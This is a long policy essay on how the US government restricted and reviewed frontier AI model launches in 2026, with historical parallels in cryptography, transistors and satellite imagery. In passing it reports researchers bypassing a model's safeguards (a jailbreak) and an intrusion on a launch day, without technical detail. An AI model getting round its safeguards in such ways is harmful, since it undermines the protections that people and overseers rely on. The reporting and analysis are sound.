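OpenAI tried to avoid the same outcome. It had shown GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before the launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met officials at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

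On 24 June Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the next day Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the request to limit the launch came from the White House. The order against Anthropic had come from Commerce, however, and the labs were unsure who was in charge. The framework that the June order called for did not exist yet. Gold's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

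OpenAI's public account was milder than the memo. On 26 June, it announced a preview for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which suggests that OpenAI was only informing officials. Altman's remarks suggest that it was asking their permission. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI presumably proposed the names, because it called the customers its partners. It published none of the names, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials turned anyone down.

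The company also objected that the process kept its best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and international partners. It said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but conceded that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools.

On 8 July the administration allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly, and it went on general sale the next day, 13 days after the preview began. If a fifth of revenue depends on the newest model, as assumed earlier, the delay cost OpenAI at most about $0.36 billion in revenue. This estimate uses the company's end-of-year run rate of $50 billion, and the rate was probably lower in June.

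Under a longer restriction, a lab's sales would depend heavily on which customers the government approved. A lab as reliant on a few big accounts as Anthropic can keep a good part of its sales if it gets them onto a list of 20. A list of defenders would bring in much less. Anthropic's newest model might earn $13 billion a year on general sale. To earn that from 200 organisations, Anthropic would need each to spend an average of $65 million a year on that model alone.

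### The secret framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration finished its framework for reviewing covered models in early August, having discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, but declined to publish it. According to Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the reviews would apply only to the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

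The Semafor columnist who defended the secrecy admitted that nobody would accept secret tests for cars or new drugs. But he thought there was little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. Hiding the procedure still makes a launch harder to plan, because a lab needs to know how long a review takes and who signs off on it.

The exemption for cheaper models spares small companies a burden, but it may not work well for long. In Anthropic's tests after the June shutdown, even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the attack code that had alarmed officials. A framework that covers only the best models will also miss anything a foreign lab releases for free.

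In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, so that it could secure American systems before sharing the models, according to a Politico story that Reuters relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico cited two unnamed sources, one of them a senior administration official. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them before the model launched in June. If British testers have to wait, labs will have to launch later or with less outside testing, neither of which makes American systems safer.

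The government next created a body that might bring some order to this. On 29 September the heads of several AI companies signed an accord with the president on internal safety controls and independent audits, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as voluntary. On 4 October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

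The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the Force, is to build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate delayed notification. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

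On 3 December officials met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will stop its models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and a committee of independent board members should have met to check compliance.

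These steps cover how labs control their own models, not who may buy a new model or how long officials may delay a launch. The reporting system could still make restrictions more common, because a jailbreak report led to the June order and officials will now receive many more such reports. A lab that expects to lose 18 days of sales over a report has a reason to delay reporting. The Force could weaken that incentive by promising labs time to fix a problem before it considers a restriction.

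### Selling two versions of one model

A lab can avoid much of the conflict by offering everyone a version with strict safeguards and vetted users a fuller version. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI did so with GPT-6 Astra in September.

A lab can make the fuller version in two ways. Anthropic removes some of the safeguards around the model, which takes little work and leaves it with one set of weights to maintain. OpenAI had earlier trained a special variant of GPT-5.5 to refuse fewer security requests, according to the news site Claw Times. Ordinary users got the standard model, verified defenders got more precise safeguards, and only defenders of critical infrastructure got the special variant. A separately trained variant can work better, but the lab has to train and test it again for each new generation.

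For a state that fears misuse, a split product is the best arrangement tried so far. Officials need to worry about only a small group of users, and the lab loses little more than what the public would have paid for hacking skills. A split product also makes it easier to replace a list of approved customers with an application process. On 6 October Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The companies it had already chosen for Glasswing moved to a level called Specialized Access.

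The split is only as effective as the safeguards on the public version, and the June shutdown began when Amazon's researchers bypassed one of those safeguards. Vetting can also fail, as the intrusion on Mythos Preview's launch day showed.

A split also fails if the state wants to exploit the flaws a model finds, because the vetted defenders would repair them. An agency collecting ways into foreign computers would want a much shorter list with no software makers on it. Nothing published suggests that officials shortened the Mythos list for this reason, but the April objection would have had that effect.

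### Has voluntary review become licensing?

The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that government review now amounts to licensing. Its report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and chooses when the public may have them, all without authority from Congress. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, had warned in June that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements.

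The June order does not make it an offence for a lab to sell without permission, as a licensing law would. But two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI changed its plan for an open launch because officials asked, and waited for their approval before going further. A company in that position behaves as if it needs a licence, even though, as Fortune notes, OpenAI describes its restriction as voluntary.

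Labs may even be worse off under a process called voluntary than under a licensing law. Such a law would normally set published criteria and a deadline, and a company denied a license could ask for reasons and go to court. The current framework does not publicly offer labs any of these protections. Labs that depend on the state have the most to gain from formal rules because they are least able to refuse to take part.

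The Center for American Progress, a critic of the government's actions, accepts that Anthropic's models may have justified them and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a congressional override. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told CNN that the government can properly recall a dangerous product but called its handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

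The best argument for these lists is that they give developers time to repair software before attackers have the same tools. Mythos Preview provides strong evidence for this. In less than two months, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. One of the earliest was a 27-year-old weakness in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the slow part, so a general release in April would have given attackers the model while most of that work remained.

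On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI apparently had one by 25 June, sooner than Anthropic had hoped and 11 weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview. That gives the government a reasonable argument for restricting GPT-5.6 as well, because one lab's caution achieves little if its rival sells the same ability to everyone.

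The 13-day restriction on GPT-5.6 left very little time to repair anything. Organisations that had just received the model would barely have finished setting it up. Officials have published no account of flaws that they or the 20 partners fixed in that time, and OpenAI described the period as one of further testing. The month of government access before the launch was probably more useful. The restriction was too short to protect the country's software, and officials did not need to choose OpenAI's customers to check its safeguards.

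### Who gets on the list and who is left out

Early access to a frontier model is valuable, so whoever grants it can use it to reward friends. A security company with GPT-5.6 could offer its clients a better audit than a competitor without it. A 13-day lead hardly matters, but a year-long lead could put the competitor out of business.

The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Outsiders could not tell if it had, because OpenAI did not name its 20 customers and Anthropic did not name its 150 new members. Lutnick also kept the power to change the Mythos 5 list whenever he liked. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who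 has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained of "just appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out".

Labs can show favouritism too. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell computing power to Anthropic. There was a good reason to include them, because much of the world relies on software they run. But a smaller cloud company could fairly object that its larger competitors got to repair their systems first.

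The government could easily fix some of this by publishing the grounds for approval, giving each list of approved customers an expiry date, and releasing the names once the model is on general sale, when secrecy no longer protects anyone. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run this kind of cybersecurity work. That would take the choice of customers away from officials and from a company with products to sell, though the body would need access to the government's and the company's secrets to do it well.

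The defenders left off the list are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The list had 200 members in June, at most 0.1% of that number. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait nearly two months for access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Government control narrowed the list further, since the Mythos 5 list contained only American organisations.

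Unlisted defenders still benefit from the work of the listed ones. When a partner repairs a web browser or the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, everyone who installs the update is safer. A few well-chosen organisations can therefore protect a very large number of people. They cannot protect a system that a hospital or a water company built for itself, because nobody on the list will examine it. Publishing repairs also carries a risk, since attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not updated.

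The June order makes some provision for this. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The clearinghouse may be more useful than the tools to a small hospital, which probably has nobody with time to check 200 suspected flaws but could install a repair that somebody else had tested.

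## Publication, staff and investors under secrecy

The restrictions of 2026 ended within weeks, too soon for many researchers to resign over them or shareholders to lose patience. If a state withheld a lab's best work for years, the problems would be harder. The lab would still have to recruit people who want to publish, employ foreigners whom the government will not clear, and raise money from investors who can't find out what they own.

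### Secret discoveries that outsiders made again

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made one of the most valuable discoveries in modern cryptography and earned nothing from it. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, argued that this was unnecessary, and in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them from a large enough product.

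GCHQ kept the method secret and made little use of it, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found it independently, and it became known as RSA after their initials. They published it, MIT patented it in the United States, and the three founded a company to sell it. Another security firm bought the company in 1996 for more than $200 million. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

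The secrecy lasted 24 years, but GCHQ and its allies had sole knowledge of the method for less than four. After 1977 the secrecy mostly kept Cocks and Ellis from getting any credit. The American government did better by funding research openly. It had helped pay for the MIT work, so it could use RSA without paying royalties.

Secrets last longer when few outsiders study the subject. In 1974, IBM engineers designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard found a powerful general technique for attacking ciphers of that kind. IBM kept the technique secret at the NSA's request for about 16 years, until academics published it around 1990. In 1994, IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed that the company had known about it since 1974.

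Keeping the attack secret did IBM very little harm, because the company had strengthened its own cipher against it and could go on selling the cipher. An AI lab could likewise go on selling its model if it kept quiet about a flaw that the model had found.

Far more people work on frontier AI than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in about 11 weeks. This suggests a general AI capability would stay secret for months, not decades. But historians can only study secrets that came out, so the known cases probably understate how long secrets last.

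### Orders against inventors

In 1978 the US government tried to use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 to silence outsiders. The act lets defence agencies examine patent applications. If an agency decides that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, which bars the inventor from publishing or patenting it, even if it was made with private money. An order lasts up to a year, but agencies can keep renewing it. An inventor who breaks one can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

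That April the patent office sent orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who had built a cheap voice scrambler with some friends. Both men objected publicly, and Davida's university backed him. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a quieter arrangement. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. Davida was the group's only dissenter. Researchers submitted papers over the following years, and the agency seldom objected.

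A company that needs the government's goodwill is more likely to comply with a polite request. In 1989 Xerox wanted to publish new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but it withheld the paper after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, got a copy that was already circulating and posted it on the internet, so withholding the paper did not keep the ciphers secret.

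Patent secrecy orders would rarely affect an AI lab's main secrets, because the patent office sees only what people try to patent, and labs mostly protect weights and training methods as trade secrets.

Review before publication might also burden a frontier lab less than it burdened a university in 1981, because the labs already withhold a great deal for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for instance, left out the model's size and training method. Individual researchers lose more than the labs do, because a scientist who cannot publish has little to show the next employer. The lab may then have to pay more to hire scientists.

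### How Bell Labs announced the transistor

In December 1947, researchers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first transistor, the tiny switch now used in all computer chips. Managers kept it quiet for about six months while lawyers prepared the patents, and they worried that the armed forces would classify it. On 23 June 1948 they demonstrated it to military officers. The military did not order them to keep it secret, and a week later they showed it to the press.

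The military benefited from this. It became an early customer and by 1953 was paying for about half of Bell Labs' transistor research. AT&T licensed the technology to other companies for an advance of $25,000 each, and a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents for free. Much of the money from transistors went to other firms, such as Texas Instruments and Sony.

AT&T could accept that because it earned its money from telephone calls. A frontier lab has no monopoly to rely on. The week's notice also gave officers little time to think of objections, and in 1948 they had not seen a competitor's product that demonstrated what the invention could do. After the alarm over Mythos, OpenAI gave the government a month with GPT-5.6 and ended up with a restricted launch.

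### Foreign researchers

Secrecy rules that exclude foreigners would hurt American AI labs badly. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers by their papers at a leading conference, found that 38% of the top group working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures don't measure citizenship, and some of the researchers have since become Americans. Most of those who studied in China seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, found in 2025 that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one.

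Labs rarely publish their employees' nationalities. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. If a third of them were foreign nationals, a citizens-only rule for a project would exclude nearly 1,800 people before the government investigated anyone.

Citizens face delays too. In 2024 and 2025 the government took about eight months, on average, to process a new top secret clearance. If a lab puts a researcher forward on the day it discovers something, the researcher might get access four months after the assumed four-month lead has ended. Investigators also look at foreign relatives and foreign property, so naturalised citizens may wait longer or be refused. The lab can avoid some of the delay by having people cleared in advance, but it has to guess whom it will need.

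Labs have a real problem with spies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could get jobs there under false identities, or that outsiders could press its employees to hand over sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Background checks help catch false identities. A nationality rule is much cruder, because it excludes thousands of loyal foreigners and admits citizens with large debts.

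Excluding researchers as security risks can help the rival state it is meant to guard against. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American military projects during the Second World War. In 1950, officials who suspected him of communist sympathies took away his clearance. He spent five years under partial house arrest, left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles. One famous case can't show how often this happens, but a state that pushes out a researcher also gives up control of what the researcher knows.

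China has tried to keep AI knowledge from leaving by restricting travel. In March 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding passports. Such limits keep knowledge in the country while they last, but they also give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to return.

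Visas give the American government leverage even over staff who don't handle secrets. Anthropic lists visa decisions affecting its employees among the ways officials might retaliate against it, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article relaying a Politico report. A lab whose best staff need visas may therefore agree to withhold a model even if it has no government contracts.

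### What a listed company may leave out

Anthropic has answered to public shareholders since its listing in November. It sold shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and the first trade was at $111.50. The sale raised $81.3 billion, with about $79.4 billion going to the company and the rest to existing holders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A separate private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC raised another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

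American law requires a listed company to publish regular accounts and tell investors about important risks, but Exchange Act Rule 0-6 forbids it to include classified information in its filings. The company sends the material to the relevant agency. If the agency confirms in writing that the material is classified, or that it is still deciding whether it is, the company files that statement in place of the material. A parallel rule covers the documents for a share sale.

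Another provision, section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act, can excuse a company from the duty to keep accurate books and proper accounting controls in a matter of national security. The head of an agency must order this in writing, under presidential authority, and state the facts that justify it. The order expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and Congress's intelligence committees receive an annual summary. The section does not excuse anyone from the general ban on misleading investors.

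Defence companies have for decades reported to investors on secret work they cannot fully describe. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, reported a $950 million loss on a classified programme in its aeronautics division. It told shareholders that the contract had a fixed price and that the work had run into design, integration and testing problems, but not what it was building. This and losses on other programmes cut the company's quarterly profit to $342 million, from about $1.6 billion a year earlier. The shares fell by about a tenth that day, and some shareholders soon sued, claiming managers had misled them about the company's control over such risks.

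Lockheed's investors could see how much money the company had lost, when, and in which division. They could also assume that the Pentagon wanted the product and would pay something for it. Investors in a lab that withheld a commercial model would know much less, because the lost sales would not appear in its accounts.

The classified-information exception would not cover most of what happened to AI labs in 2026. An export order is not classified, even when the letter imposing it is confidential, and companies routinely tell shareholders about such letters. Nvidia learned on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. Six days later it announced that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. A company has even less legal protection for keeping quiet about a voluntary request from the White House. If the request has a large effect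 on sales, a listed company that stays silent risks a lawsuit, even if officials asked it not to disclose the request.

### What Anthropic told investors about government orders

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, 11 days before the export order, and published a later version on 26 October. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that an October draft described the president's February order to agencies, the Pentagon's supply-chain label and the June shutdown. Anthropic warned that similar actions could follow and that it might suffer "material revenue losses" from the February order and the label. It also warned of harm to its reputation with commercial customers, who may hesitate to rely on a supplier that is fighting the government.

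The Pentagon dispute was still in court when the prospectus came out. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes these rulings and lists nationalisation as another political risk to the company.

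Anthropic also disclosed that the Pentagon had suggested it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry, to force the company to drop its limits on military use, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Officials never carried out the threat. The founders' letter in the prospectus mentions that the company works with governments on "intelligence collection". Investors therefore know that such work exists but not what it involves, much as Lockheed's investors know that it builds secret aircraft.

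Other warnings are vaguer. Anthropic says its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also says it cannot promise to identify correctly which capabilities it should restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Shareholders therefore bear the risk that the company withholds something harmless and loses sales, or sells something dangerous and provokes another order.

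In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) argues that Anthropic may have left out the danger that the government could take control of the company for much less than investors paid.

Risk sections are weak evidence of what a company expects. Lawyers write them to prevent lawsuits, and Anthropic's ran to 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The description of the June order is more useful because it reports an event that happened. Investors seem to have found the order tolerable. In June, Fortune questioned whether Anthropic's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for a government willing to switch off its main product overnight. Five months later the company was worth about $2 trillion. But those investors had seen a public order that lasted 18 days, so their confidence doesn't show much about how they would price a secret order with no end date.

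### A capability the company can neither sell nor describe

A listed lab could legally keep such a capability secret if it were financially small. Accountants often treat anything below 5% of a company's earnings as probably too minor to matter to investors, although the Securities and Exchange Commission warns against relying on that figure alone. Applying the 5% threshold loosely to sales gives $3.25 billion a year at Anthropic's July run rate. A secret model built under a $200 million Pentagon contract would be far below that, and its cost would not stand out in the company's research spending.

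Withholding the newest general model would be hard to hide. On the earlier assumption, Anthropic would lose a fifth of its revenue, and investors would notice. They would probably blame competition, since the accounts would look much like those from its slow third quarter.

The company would then have to be careful about what it said. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the main rule against securities fraud, but that a half-truth can. Executives could be liable if they blamed slow sales on competition when they knew that an order was responsible. Separate rules on quarterly and annual reports require companies to discuss known trends that are likely to affect their results. A lab might keep a short restriction quiet between two quarterly reports, which come about three months apart, nearly the length of the four-month lead assumed earlier. A brief secret is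 therefore much easier to reconcile with a stock market listing than a long one.

Secrecy would also interfere with pay, because labs pay their researchers largely in shares. Anyone who knows important secret information about a listed company must either disclose it or not trade the shares. Cleared engineers cannot disclose it, so they could not sell their shares until the information became public or stopped mattering, unless they had arranged the sales before learning it. Engineers choosing between projects may well avoid one that prevents them from selling their shares, and the state would lose some of the people it most wants.

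The company would have the same difficulty when it raised money. If there were a secret order against its best product, new investors who didn't know about it would pay too much for their shares. The company could postpone the sale, or warn in general terms that the government might restrict its products, but that warning could itself mislead investors if the government had already done so. A lab with Anthropic's cash could wait a year or two, but one that needed money for its next training run could not.

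Directors would have to make these decisions without being able to explain them. Lockheed's board has a committee for classified business, made up of directors with security clearances, and an AI lab could set up a similar one. The other directors would have to trust it, even if the secret work used much of the company's computing power.

Directors' duties to shareholders depend partly on the type of company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must act loyally, inform themselves properly and obey the law, so they do not breach their duties by complying with a valid secrecy order. Voluntary secrecy is harder to justify, so a board that gave up a fifth of the company's revenue to please officials would need to show that it expected the company to benefit, for example through future contracts or a lower risk of something worse.

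Anthropic's directors have more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might mark down the shares for this reason. Under Delaware law, directors who balance profit against the company's public purpose are generally not liable if they have no personal interest in the decision, inform themselves, and do not choose something no sensible person would approve. A listed company's shareholders can sue over that balance if they together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening price, $2 million is about 18,000 shares.

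The same freedom lets the board refuse a request to withhold a model if it thinks secrecy would harm the public. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure". He was referring to pressure to release models too early. A secret request to withhold a model would test that promise, but shareholders could not see whether the company kept it.

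Public shareholders could do little about a classified agreement. The founders' special share outvotes all of them, so they can sue or sell their shares but cannot replace the board. If they sued, the government could ask the court to exclude the evidence as a state secret, and the case might end before anyone outside the company learned what the directors had agreed to.

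## Exclusivity clauses: paying to be the only customer

A state can use an exclusivity clause to pay a lab to stop selling a model to anyone else. Because the lab has agreed, officials don't have to prove that disclosure would damage national security, and a lab that breaks its promise faces a claim for damages rather than prosecution. But the clause binds only the company that signs it, which matters more in AI than it did in satellite photography, where the US government paid for secrecy in 2001.

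### What the lab promises not to sell

The cost of an exclusivity clause depends on what it covers:

| The clause covers | What the lab gives up | What it may still sell |
|---|---|---|
| A period, such as four months | The months when a new model earns most | The model to everyone afterwards, and older models throughout |
| A use, such as finding flaws in other people's software | Customers who want that use | The same model for everything else |
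| A territory | Customers there | The same model elsewhere |
| A model version | Other buyers for that version | Its general models |

Limits on use and territory are hard to enforce for the same reasons that filters and nationality checks are. A foreign firm can also buy through an American subsidiary.

If an exclusivity clause names only one model version, the lab gives up little, because it can release a successor with the same skill a few months later. The state will therefore want the clause to cover any model with that skill, which requires someone to decide which models have it.

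A customer can also buy exclusive use of capacity. Germany's interior ministry has bought dedicated satellite time from the American company Planet Labs (*Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract*, 2026). Germany is sure to get its pictures, and Planet can still sell pictures from its other satellites. A similar contract with an AI lab would reserve computers for the state without keeping the model from other customers.

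### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

American companies need a federal licence to photograph the Earth from space. In the 1990s the government began to license satellites with sharp cameras, on condition that it could restrict their pictures for national security or foreign policy reasons. This power became known as shutter control.

Space Imaging's Ikonos satellite, launched in 1999, could pick out objects a metre across. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, no other American commercial satellite took such sharp pictures. The Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency could have invoked shutter control, but it signed a contract instead. *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, reports that Space Imaging agreed not to supply its Ikonos pictures of the region to anyone else. The restriction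 also covered pictures the satellite had taken since 11 September.

News reports gave different prices, probably because the deal had two parts. Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL* puts the exclusive rights at $1,912,500 a month. According to UPI (2001), the agency also paid $20 per square kilometre for pictures, with a minimum of 10,000 square kilometres. That adds at least $200,000, for a total of about $2.1 million a month.

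The agency had a legal reason to buy. Using shutter control against news organisations would have looked like prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. According to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, an association of broadcast news directors had promised to challenge the power in court the first time officials used it. The contract let the agency keep the pictures from the public without testing the power in court, and nobody else had a clear ground to sue.

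The agency also wanted the Ikonos pictures because it could share them with allies and aid organisations. Military satellites probably saw about ten times more detail, but their images were secret. The contract also covered the satellite's time over the war zone. *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone* (Lumpkin, 2001) notes that this kept the Taliban from learning where American forces were looking. It also kept the public from checking the Pentagon's account of the damage.

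A Space Imaging executive told Lumpkin that the deal was "a wonderful business transaction". According to Rowberg (2002), in *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a report for Congress, the company was struggling, and the wider industry had never made a profit and still depended largely on federal purchases.

Accounts of who wanted the deal differ. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that the company had started the discussions, which grew out of talks in August about a volume discount. Creative Loafing Tampa gave a more hostile account, in which the Pentagon made the decision on 11 October, after reports of heavy civilian casualties, and backdated the agreement to the start of the bombing. Copple's dates suggest that the casualties were not the only reason, but a volume discount doesn't explain why the agency wanted to stop others from buying.

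The contract ran month by month. In November the agency extended it and said it would keep the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002. The exclusivity then lapsed and the company put the pictures on sale. Officials do not seem to have explained why they let the exclusivity end. By then, though, the Taliban had lost their last major city, so there was less to hide.

An American competitor, DigitalGlobe, was also about to start work. On 18 October 2001 it had launched QuickBird, a satellite with a sharper camera than Ikonos. Dawn's *Pentagon blocks news pictures to media* reports that DigitalGlobe would not have objected to selling the government its whole capacity over Afghanistan. The agency could therefore have bought secrecy again, but it would have had to pay two companies instead of one.

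The agency did not buy exclusive rights to satellite images for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. By then it had signed large contracts with two satellite companies, which guaranteed purchases but left the companies free to sell to others. *U.S. Allows Dissemination Of Satellite Photos of Iraq* (Regalado, 2003) describes a television producer who already had 290 satellite photos on his hard drive and expected many more.

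Each new supplier makes secrecy more expensive and less reliable. If three companies can photograph the same airfield, exclusive contracts with only two of them hide nothing, so the third can charge almost as much as secrecy is worth to the buyer. A company that belongs to a rival state might refuse to sell at any price.

### From contracts to requests

In 2020 the Commerce Department rewrote its satellite licensing rules to take account of this. It now sorts satellites into three tiers by comparing their pictures with what others already sell:

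- If buyers can get substantially the same pictures from a source that the department does not regulate, such as a foreign company, it imposes only the minimum conditions in the law.
- If only other American licence holders sell such pictures, it can also order temporary limits on what the company collects or sells.
- If nobody sells them, it can add special conditions. These normally expire after a year and rarely last beyond three.

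The 2026 war with Iran showed that officials can get satellite pictures withheld without an order or an exclusivity clause. In March Planet Labs, which runs more than 200 satellites, delayed its pictures of the region by four days and then by two weeks. The company said this was its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In early April Planet told customers that the government had asked suppliers for an "indefinite withhold of imagery". It would release pictures of the area taken since 9 March only case by case, according to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). Vantor, the other big American supplier, set its own limits.

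IBTimes UK's *Leaked Space Force Document Reveals Pentagon Guidance to Satellite Firms* reports, citing another outlet, that American military customers kept receiving Planet's pictures without delay. They therefore got much of what the mapping agency had bought in 2001, and nobody has reported that they paid extra for it. The government is one of Planet's largest customers, so the company had a strong commercial reason to agree. A lab that depends on public contracts would be in the same position, and the state would have little reason to negotiate a price for exclusivity it could get by asking.

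The request has lasted much longer than the Ikonos contract. Planet kept the limits during a ceasefire in April, and in July *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) announced that the company was restoring Middle East pictures. But by November, according to a New York Times report relayed in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces are not officially stationed. Nobody has to decide every month whether keeping Planet's pictures secret is still worth $2 million, as the agency did with Ikonos pictures in 2001.

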